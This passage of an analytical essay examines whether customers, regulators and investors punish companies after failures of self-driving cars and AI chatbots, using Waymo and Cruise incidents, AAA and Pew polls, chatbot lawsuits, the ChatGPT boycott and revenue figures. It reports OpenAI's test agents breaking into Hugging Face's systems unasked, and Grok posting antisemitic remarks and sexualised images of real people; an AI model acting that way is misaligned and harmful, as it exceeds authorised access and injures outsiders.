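Freeway service began to return at the end of July, and September was Waymo's busiest month in the state. If the incidents had frightened riders away, rides should have stayed low, so the dip looks more like the result of slower routes than of lost trust. Fear may still have slowed growth a little, since September was only about 8% above April's peak, and 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove that quarter had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also that Waymo may have been preparing new areas.

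Waymo's cars also seem to be getting safer. They had 201 collisions in California that quarter, down from 291 the quarter before, even though they drove 18% further. Those figures include any contact, however slight.

The freeway problem came back in November. Three Waymo cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard". The company also suspended freeway service in other states, and at the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It continued to operate on ordinary streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still calls Waymo the "virtually undisputed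 leader", ahead of Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, which the ban did not cover.

### The crash, the concealment and the regulator

Cruise suffered more than Uber, even though Uber's car killed someone and Cruise's did not. The crash alone doesn't explain this, because the DMV knew by 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian and still let Cruise carry passengers for another three weeks. The DMV issued its order 11 days after receiving the full video, stating both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian at about the same time as it learned that Cruise had omitted this, so nobody can be sure how it would have treated a company that had described the dragging on the first day.

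Waymo's collision with the child is a rough comparison. Waymo reported it to the federal safety regulator the same day, published its own account, and kept its permits. Its openness probably helped, but Waymo also had much less to admit, because the child's injuries were minor and the car had braked hard.

Severe penalties for concealment can make hiding a failure not worth the risk. Suppose that a company would lose $10 million by admitting a failure, and would be caught hiding it one time in four. Hiding it then loses less on average unless being caught costs more than $40 million. The $2.1 million in penalties would hardly have mattered to Cruise, on which General Motors had spent billions, but losing its permits did. If Quinn Emanuel is right that nobody meant to deceive the DMV, Cruise never weighed hiding the failure against admitting it, but other companies can learn from what happened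 to it.

Customers had almost no part in Cruise's collapse. Most of the public learned about the dragging when the DMV suspended the service, so riders never had to decide whether to ride again. Waymo's riders did have that choice, and they kept riding. In both cases, regulators imposed the main penalties on behalf of people outside the cars. This fits the theory of externalities better than it fits the cat argument, which assumes that the buyer is the one who is horrified.

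The suspension's effect on General Motors is harder to judge. Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo expanded, which must have made Cruise a worse investment. But Cruise was already losing billions of dollars, and Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned Argo AI without any comparable scandal. The scandal may only have made General Motors give up sooner.

### What happened to public fear

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has repeatedly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

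| Survey | Afraid | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after Tempe |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Before the Cruise crash |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Months after the Cruise crash |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points, to 73%, after Herzberg's death. The April survey had 1,014 respondents and a margin of error of four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. Overall fear was still 71% a year later, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. But both figures were below the 78% recorded in early 2017, before any self-driving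 test car had killed a pedestrian. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any event as memorable as the crash.

The Cruise crash had no such visible effect. The big increase came months before it, in early 2023, when *AAA Survey Finds Fear of Self-Driving Cars Is Increasing* (Hope, 2023) reported a 13-point jump. In a report on the same survey by the radio station WTOP (*AAA*, 2023), AAA's Greg Brannon linked the loss of trust to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing vehicle technology. He meant systems such as Tesla's, which steer and brake but require the driver to pay attention. AAA did not test his explanation, but if he is right, crashes involving these systems made people more afraid of self-driving cars.

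In early 2024, 66% of drivers surveyed feared self-driving cars and 25% were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the share who were afraid fell to 61% in January 2025. That drop is close to what chance alone could produce.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026), based on surveys of about 2,000 drivers a year, reports that trust in the two highest levels of automation and comfort with robotaxis both fell over the period. Comfort with driverless trains rose, so people were not simply turning against automation. The foundation suspects that news of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes is partly responsible for the declines, but its survey cannot show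 this.

Waymo can set ridership records while public trust falls because it needs only a small part of the public as riders. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. The 23% who would be at least somewhat comfortable represent about 60 million people. Among those who had taken a ride, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

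Some of that gap exists because nervous people don't try the cars. But Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in an October 2026 Cox Automotive survey said riding had improved their opinion. About one in five people in that survey had ridden in a robotaxi, four times Pew's figure, so the two samples probably differ a good deal.

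### How safe is safe enough, and who gets the blame

Among the people in Cox's survey who had never taken a robotaxi, 64% wanted self-driving cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to measure how much safer the cars would need to be. They asked 499 people in China whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable, telling some that the risk came from human drivers and others that it came from self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them as readily. Half of the participants hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current level.

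On American roads, being five times as safe would mean one death in about 425 million miles, and being a hundred times as safe would mean one in 8.5 billion. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take a little over three years to cover 425 million miles and more than 60 years to cover 8.5 billion. No company could soon prove from its record of deaths that it met the stricter standard, although less serious crashes would give some indication much earlier.

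People want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers partly because of how they rate their own driving. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that many people consider themselves better drivers than average. Someone who believes this would see a car that is only as safe as the average driver as less safe than driving themselves. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their cars much safer than the average driver, provided that customers can tell the difference.

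How much a company has to fear from a crash also depends on whom people blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

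The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, though it also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

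A robotaxi has no human driver to blame for a crash, so its maker has a stronger incentive to prevent one than a company whose system makes most of the driving decisions but leaves a human legally responsible. The latter company can sell its system to millions of drivers, and many of the system's failures are blamed on them.

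## What customers and investors did after chatbot and agent failures

Chatbot users can switch in minutes, usually for free, because several companies offer similar assistants, whereas someone who dislikes Waymo has few other driverless taxis to choose from. If customers punish harmful behaviour anywhere in the AI industry, they are therefore most likely to punish chatbot companies.

Because selected examples could support almost any conclusion, this section includes a case only if major news organisations reported it widely, the public could name the company, and someone published figures on usage, revenue or investment for the months that followed. These criteria still favour companies that survived. A start-up that loses its few thousand customers after a chatbot failure rarely makes the news, and private companies prefer to announce user numbers when they are good.

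The cases also differ in who had reason to be angry. Some products harmed their own users, and others harmed outsiders. In the case where the most people seem to have switched, customers were objecting to a decision by the company's managers, and no product had failed.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months in intense conversation with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death.

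OpenAI's reported total of ChatGPT users kept rising after these cases, even if they drove some people away. The company claimed about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when the Raines sued, and 900 million by late February 2026 (9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy* (2026)). In November 2026 it told investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026)), which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. All of these figures rely on OpenAI's own unaudited counts.

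One sign that the lawsuits may have hurt ChatGPT is an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower, also cited by 9to5Mac, that its monthly users grew by only 5% between August and November 2025, while those of Google's Gemini grew by 30%. Some parents may have moved their children to another chatbot. But Google released much better models in those months, and ChatGPT already had so many users that it had fewer people left to win over. These two factors could explain the difference without the lawsuits.

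Both companies changed their products anyway. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November, which meant turning away customers who wanted to stay. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families. The pressure came mainly from courts, politicians and the press. A federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025, so Character.AI faced a possible trial.

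Most users stayed, which isn't surprising because people judge a chatbot mainly by their own conversations. A chatbot that is dangerous for a desperate teenager can still be pleasant for an adult who asks it for recipes.

### Grok's victims were mostly not its customers

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it less politically cautious, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

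Another US agency, the General Services Administration, which buys software for the federal government, left xAI out of a group of AI agreements it announced that August. Wired reported that the posts were the reason. The agency signed an agreement with xAI in late September, about seven weeks later.

Around the start of 2026, users discovered that Grok would turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Investors seemed unconcerned, as xAI announced $20 billion in new funding on 6 January, while the scandal was in the news. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of American chatbot users rose that month.

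The people in the photographs may never have used Grok, in which case they could not stop using it in protest. The customers were the people asking for the images, and some new users may have joined for that purpose. Because users wanted the behaviour that harmed outsiders, only governments had a reason to stop it.

Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of Grok, in February and went public in June at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). That valuation is poor evidence of how investors judged Grok, because they were also investing in SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses.

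In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The victim was again an outsider, but this incident is closer than Grok's to what safety researchers fear, because no user had asked for the break-in. It gave OpenAI's customers a reason to wonder what its agents might do inside their own systems. OpenAI earns much of its money from businesses, so it could have lost revenue if customers acted on that worry.

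### The weekend people deleted ChatGPT

The clearest case of customers switching began with a dispute about military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

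OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the agreement contained the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded, but many users were unconvinced. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some accused Altman of opportunism because he had supported Anthropic's position shortly before, and that others published guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. Some also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

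The most widely quoted number comes from a Sensor Tower analyst's article, Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, which means nearly four times as many people deleted it. The article does not give the number of people, and the increase alone does not mean that a large share of users left.

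A more informative figure in the article covers 28 February to 3 March, when average daily uninstalls were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days, or three times as high. The extra uninstalls over those four days equalled eight ordinary days' worth. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, the boycott had removed an extra 0.8% of users by 3 March. Some of them will have reinstalled it or kept using ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

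Data on actual use suggest a modest loss. Lee reports that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% lower than the week before. American visits to its website on Sunday were 17% lower than the previous week, but the dates given show that this compares a Sunday with a Monday. People who use a chatbot for work use it less at weekends, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. Visits to Claude's website were 6% higher in the same comparison, so the difference in weekday probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

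### A small loss for one company and a large gain for another

Claude gained far more, relative to its size, than ChatGPT lost. Its American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, more than doubling in two days. It became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on Monday it had more downloads than ChatGPT across all American phones for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25%, so some of the newcomers were paying.

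The contrast comes mostly from the difference in audience size. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by 1%. An app-store chart also exaggerates the change, because it ranks new downloads, and most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it.

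Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew faster than usual. This matters for the cat argument because it suggests that disappointed customers blamed one company and went to its competitors instead of giving up on chatbots.

Even Claude's gain had several causes. Similarweb, which measures web traffic and app use, cautioned that reasons other than politics could explain it. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements earlier that month mocking OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's app store before the Super Bowl advertisements appeared and had stayed in the top ten since. Anthropic had also released a tool that lets people bring over what another chatbot remembers about them, which makes switching easier. The president of the United States had also just denounced the company, which brought it publicity.

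ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's App Store within days. Losing market share to ordinary competition was a more serious problem than the boycott over the Pentagon. 9to5Mac cites Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT's share of daily American chatbot users had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the boycott calls began. That is a loss of about two percentage points a month.

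OpenAI responded to the boycott. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday, and by Monday Altman had publicly conceded that the company should not have rushed the announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes him admitting that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A company may react to angry customers before it loses much money, because it can't tell on the first weekend how many more will join them.

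Users were punishing OpenAI for a business decision, not for anything ChatGPT had done. They knew whom to blame, and they knew where to go instead because Anthropic had visibly turned down the contract that OpenAI signed. After a harmful failure by a model, users usually know only whom to blame. If one chatbot turns out to encourage delusions, a user has no easy way to find out whether the next one does the same.

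### How long customers stay angry

Nobody has published data following the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend. The best evidence on how long such reactions last comes from other industries. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used records from a payment card company, covering about a fifth of American consumer spending, to study 116 occasions when a company took a controversial position on a social issue such as racial justice or reproductive rights.

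Conway and Boxell needed to know which customers would agree with each company. More than 30 million cardholders had revealed their views by giving to political groups, charities and other non-profits. Conway and Boxell trained a machine-learning model on these donors' other purchases and used it to estimate everyone else's views. They then estimated what each company would have sold without the controversy, using its past sales and those of other firms whose sales had previously risen and fallen with its own.

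When a company took a position that a quarter of consumers had heard about, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company that month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. Among other customers, the most sympathetic and the most hostile reacted about half as strongly as donors, before adjusting for changes in the company's general sales. Overall, sales rose by about 3% in the first month, partly because companies tend to take positions that their own customers like. After that, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

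The gap between customers on opposite sides shrank by about half in ten months. Among people who had not donated, it had mostly closed after a year, but among donors it was still large after two years. If an opposed customer's spending starts 12% below normal and recovers steadily to 6% below over ten months, the company loses about nine-tenths of that customer's normal monthly spending in total. That is more than brief bad publicity, but it would ruin few companies.

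A shocking failure, such as a robot cooking a family's cat, might reduce sales more than a social controversy does, because no customers would buy more to show support. In Conway and Boxell's data on social controversies, enthusiastic customers made up for the angry ones. If every customer reacted as the opposed donors did, sales would fall by 12%, which is far from enough to put an industry out of business. But a social controversy gives customers no reason to think the product itself is dangerous, so a frightening failure could have a larger effect than these figures suggest.

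The results are also hard to apply to chatbots because Conway and Boxell measured spending, and most ChatGPT users spend nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users. If the people who left were typical, about 94% of them had not been paying, and OpenAI lost little more from those users' departure than the chance to show them advertisements or sell them a subscription later.

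### Revenue after the failures

Neither company's published revenue has a dip that lines up with a failure.

| Company and period in 2026 | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to June | $16.28 billion | Company's share prospectus |
| Anthropic, July to September | About $17 billion | Company's preliminary figure |
| OpenAI, April to June | About $6.8 billion | Calculation from the reported growth rate |
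| OpenAI, July to September | About $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November | About $50 billion a year | Press report of an annualised rate |

The first figure comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. An S-1 is the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. A company can be sued for misstating its revenue in an S-1, although the half-year accounts in these filings are usually unaudited. The OpenAI figures are less well sourced. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the quarterly total, citing one person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

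Unlike the other rows, the last row gives an annualised rate, which multiplies recent sales up to a full year, so $50 billion a year means about $4.2 billion a month. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annualised figure was earlier put at about $70 billion and was reduced partly because of a different accounting treatment. The article appeared on a minor news site, but a gap that large is a good reason not to read much into small changes in these rates.

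OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the growth to new models, large price cuts and AI agents that automate customers' work. So businesses were buying more of the same type of product that had just caused the break-in. The incident may even have impressed some of them, since it showed how capable the agents were.

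But a company can lose revenue because of a failure and still grow. The cost of the failure is the difference between what the company earned and what it would have earned otherwise, which nobody observes. Suppose OpenAI would have earned $10.5 billion that quarter without the incident. The incident would then have cost it half a billion dollars, but its published revenue wouldn't show the loss. That 5% loss is proportionally about twice the average fall in an airline's value after a crash caused by pilot error, but it is easy to miss in a company that grows by half in three months.

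Comparing OpenAI with a rival helps only a little in estimating what the break-in cost it. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, so a simple comparison would put the cost near zero. But Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140% in the previous quarter, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI. If the incident also made some businesses wary of every company's agents, both firms lost sales and the comparison would miss that loss.

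Some costs of a failure never appear in revenue. A company that has lost trust may have to charge less to keep its customers. OpenAI was cutting prices that quarter, though competition is enough to explain the cuts. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS. Lawsuits take years, and a government may change the rules long after customers have forgotten the failure that prompted the change.

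A revenue slowdown is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Customers may have become more cautious about OpenAI's agents or preferred Anthropic's latest model. OpenAI may also have lost sales because it had withheld a new model on safety grounds, in which case the missing revenue would reflect its caution rather than customers punishing it for carelessness.

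### What business buyers punish

Businesses are in a better position than consumers to discipline an AI company. They can demand security audits before they buy and write penalties into contracts. They also bring in most of the money. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn notes that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

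ITPro reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue between January and September, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. That is about as much as nine million people paying $20 a month would provide over the same period. Losing one of these customers over security concerns could therefore cost Anthropic more than a boycott with millions of supporters.

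Many businesses would find it hard to leave their AI supplier. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable contracts lasting several years, and these customers have to keep paying even after a failure.

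In the best-documented case of business customers putting pressure on an AI company, they objected to a safety measure. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all prompts and answers from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to detect people using the models for new kinds of cyberattack. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic predicted the policy would be unpopular and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

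Customers objected, and OpenAI allowed eligible customers to use its most advanced models without any such storage. Thezvi lists the policy among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. In November Anthropic partly relaxed the policy. Businesses must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now do so on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The businesses hold the encryption keys, and Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the conversation.

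The buyers had a legitimate concern, since a law firm has good reasons not to leave its clients' secrets on someone else's computers. But the original rule, which burdened customers, protected possible victims of cyberattacks, who had no say in it. The compromise may protect both groups. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, which is more effort than a company would make if it only wanted to drop the rule. The compromise has an obvious weakness when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic will know that something looks wrong but won't be able to see what.

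The Pentagon was a business buyer too, and it punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on its product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead some other customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September.

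Anthropic more than replaced any customers who left. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, which summarises the company's own claims. This growth doesn't rule out losses from defying the Pentagon, for the same reason that OpenAI's growth doesn't rule out losses from the break-in.

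There is much less evidence of businesses leaving because an AI system harmed someone. Blake reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, which the company had not expected until the end of the year. Large firms can take months to make purchasing decisions, so some buyers may still have been reviewing their contracts. Others may have added a second supplier without dropping the first. Businesses can also lose access to a supplier for other reasons. According to a software executive quoted by ITPro, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone that summer because it had no other way to comply in time with a government order to block foreign nationals. A business that uses two suppliers to prepare for this will also find it easier to leave one after a failure.

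### Investors

The best-known fall in a share price after a chatbot's mistake happened in February 2023. An advertisement for Google's Bard showed it making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion, or nearly 8%, of its market value in a day. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors sold because they feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. The shares recovered within months.

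Most of the later cases involve companies that were not publicly traded at the time, so researchers cannot do event studies like the ones for airlines. Investors' willingness to provide more money is a cruder measure. In November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times).

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company said public backlash and sweeping regulation could follow even if its own models were not at fault. This is very close to Russell's claim about household robots. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the finance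 professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists are common. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers consider such a spillover possible, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

Anthropic also warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Investors bought the shares anyway, in what Metz calls the largest initial public offering in history. The following Monday, the shares were trading at $86.87, 4.7% above the offering price. Shareholders, like the companies in Shavell's model, can lose only what they have at stake, however great the damage.

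## What opinion polls show about trust in AI and its makers

Chatbot companies have kept most of their customers after failures, but customers can stay with a company they distrust. Pollsters can ask them directly what they think of it. They can also ask voters who have never used a chatbot and so have no purchases to withhold.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table uses figures from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

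| Year | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, to 52%, as ChatGPT became famous. It has hardly moved since and was 52% again in the 2026 survey, even though in the meantime parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI over their children's deaths, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that flattered users, and Grok had praised Hitler.

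The failures may still have had some effect that Pew's question doesn't measure. The question is about the spread of AI, not trust in any company, and people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 could not report becoming more worried. But nearly half of Americans were not yet in that group in 2023, and a failure that turned the public against AI should have moved some of them into it.

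The total was stable partly because concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. Fears about jobs fit this change better than news of a dangerous chatbot, which would be unlikely to worry one party and reassure the other. Since 2024, the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share has barely changed. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75% in a year (Gallup, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 55% of that age group were more concerned than excited about AI in June, a majority for the first time.

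Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the question. In South Korea, concern was only 16%. South Koreans can use the same chatbots and read about the same failures, so a country's politics and economy probably affect these answers more than any product's behaviour does.

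British polls measure opinion of the companies more directly. In January 2025, YouGov asked 5,697 adults whether they had a favourable or unfavourable view of companies that create AI models, and about 40% seem to have been unfavourable (*How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies*, 2025). By the autumn of 2026 the figure was about three in five, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026). Some of the increase could come from differences between the two surveys, since 30% seem to have chosen a neutral answer in the first. Tobacco and gambling companies, which have plenty of customers, were still far more unpopular than AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

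### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

A pollster can measure how one failure affected trust only by asking the same question shortly before and after it, as the AAA did with self-driving cars around the Tempe crash. Pew finished its 2026 survey less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, but its next survey will come too late to separate the effect of the break-in from that of other events in between.

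The Australian company Roy Morgan comes closer, because every month it asks 1,500 to 2,000 people which brands they trust and distrust, and why, without showing them a list. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow* (2026) ranks brands using answers from 17,704 people over the 12 months to June 2026. OpenAI had entered the 20 most distrusted brands one quarter earlier, according to Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; OpenAI enters the top 20* (2026). Dobbin (2026), in *Bunnings on top but Australians don't trust major supermarkets or tech companies*, a post on a food and travel blog, gives the positions for September. In the table, the most distrusted brand in the country would be in first place.

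| 12 months to | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 26th | 17th |
| March 2026 | 19th | 15th |
| June 2026 | 16th | 14th |
| September 2026 | 12th | 10th |

OpenAI fell four places in the ranking in the quarter of the break-in, after falling seven and three places in the two quarters before. Google also fell four places and Microsoft fell eleven, although neither company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Dobbin attributes OpenAI's decline to worries about data use and privacy, which were already pushing it down before the break-in. This makes it less clear that the three declines are the collective punishment that the cat argument predicts.

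But the ranking could easily miss a real reaction, because each reading shares nine months of interviews with the previous one. If 10% of people distrusted OpenAI in every month until June and 14% did from July to September, the 12-month average would rise only from 10% to 11%. A brand's position also depends on how other brands are doing. So the best available tracker shows no clear jump after the break-in, but only a very large one would have been obvious.

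Roy Morgan commented in August that distrust of OpenAI had grown without a "definable and definitive scandal". That is generous to OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over users' deaths, but the reasons people gave Roy Morgan were mostly about privacy, dishonesty, greed and the environmental cost of data centres. One respondent complained that OpenAI's chief executive believes AI could end the world "but runs the company anyway". If distrust can build up from concerns like these, one shocking incident matters less than the cat argument implies, and preventing such incidents will not be enough to keep the public's trust.

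### Using a product without trusting its maker

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them every day. The share using chatbots had risen substantially since the summer of 2024. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it.

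The people who use chatbots and the people who worry about AI could be mostly different people. If half of adults use chatbots and 52% are more concerned than excited, only 2% of adults have to be in both groups. Australian figures leave much less room for this explanation. Roy Morgan estimates that 58% of Australians aged 14 and over use AI, but only 4% of respondents to a survey by the country's privacy regulator, reported by Information Age, believed AI companies were worthy of their trust. Even if all of that 4% use AI, more than nine in ten users don't consider the companies trustworthy. The samples differ, and some people may have had no opinion, but most users must be relying on companies they don't positively trust.

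The simplest explanation is that chatbots are useful for tasks that require little trust. Someone who asks for a recipe can see whether it looks sensible, and a bad one ruins only one meal. In a British survey for King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, about 41% of people expressed a negative view of AI, but more people expected to use it in future than not.

Some people use AI because their employer tells them to, but they are probably a minority of users. In Australia, ChatGPT has 10.5 million users, while Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant most likely to be already installed on an office worker's computer, has 4 million. Anyone can use ChatGPT for free at home. Employer requirements may account for a larger share of daily use than of the total number of users.

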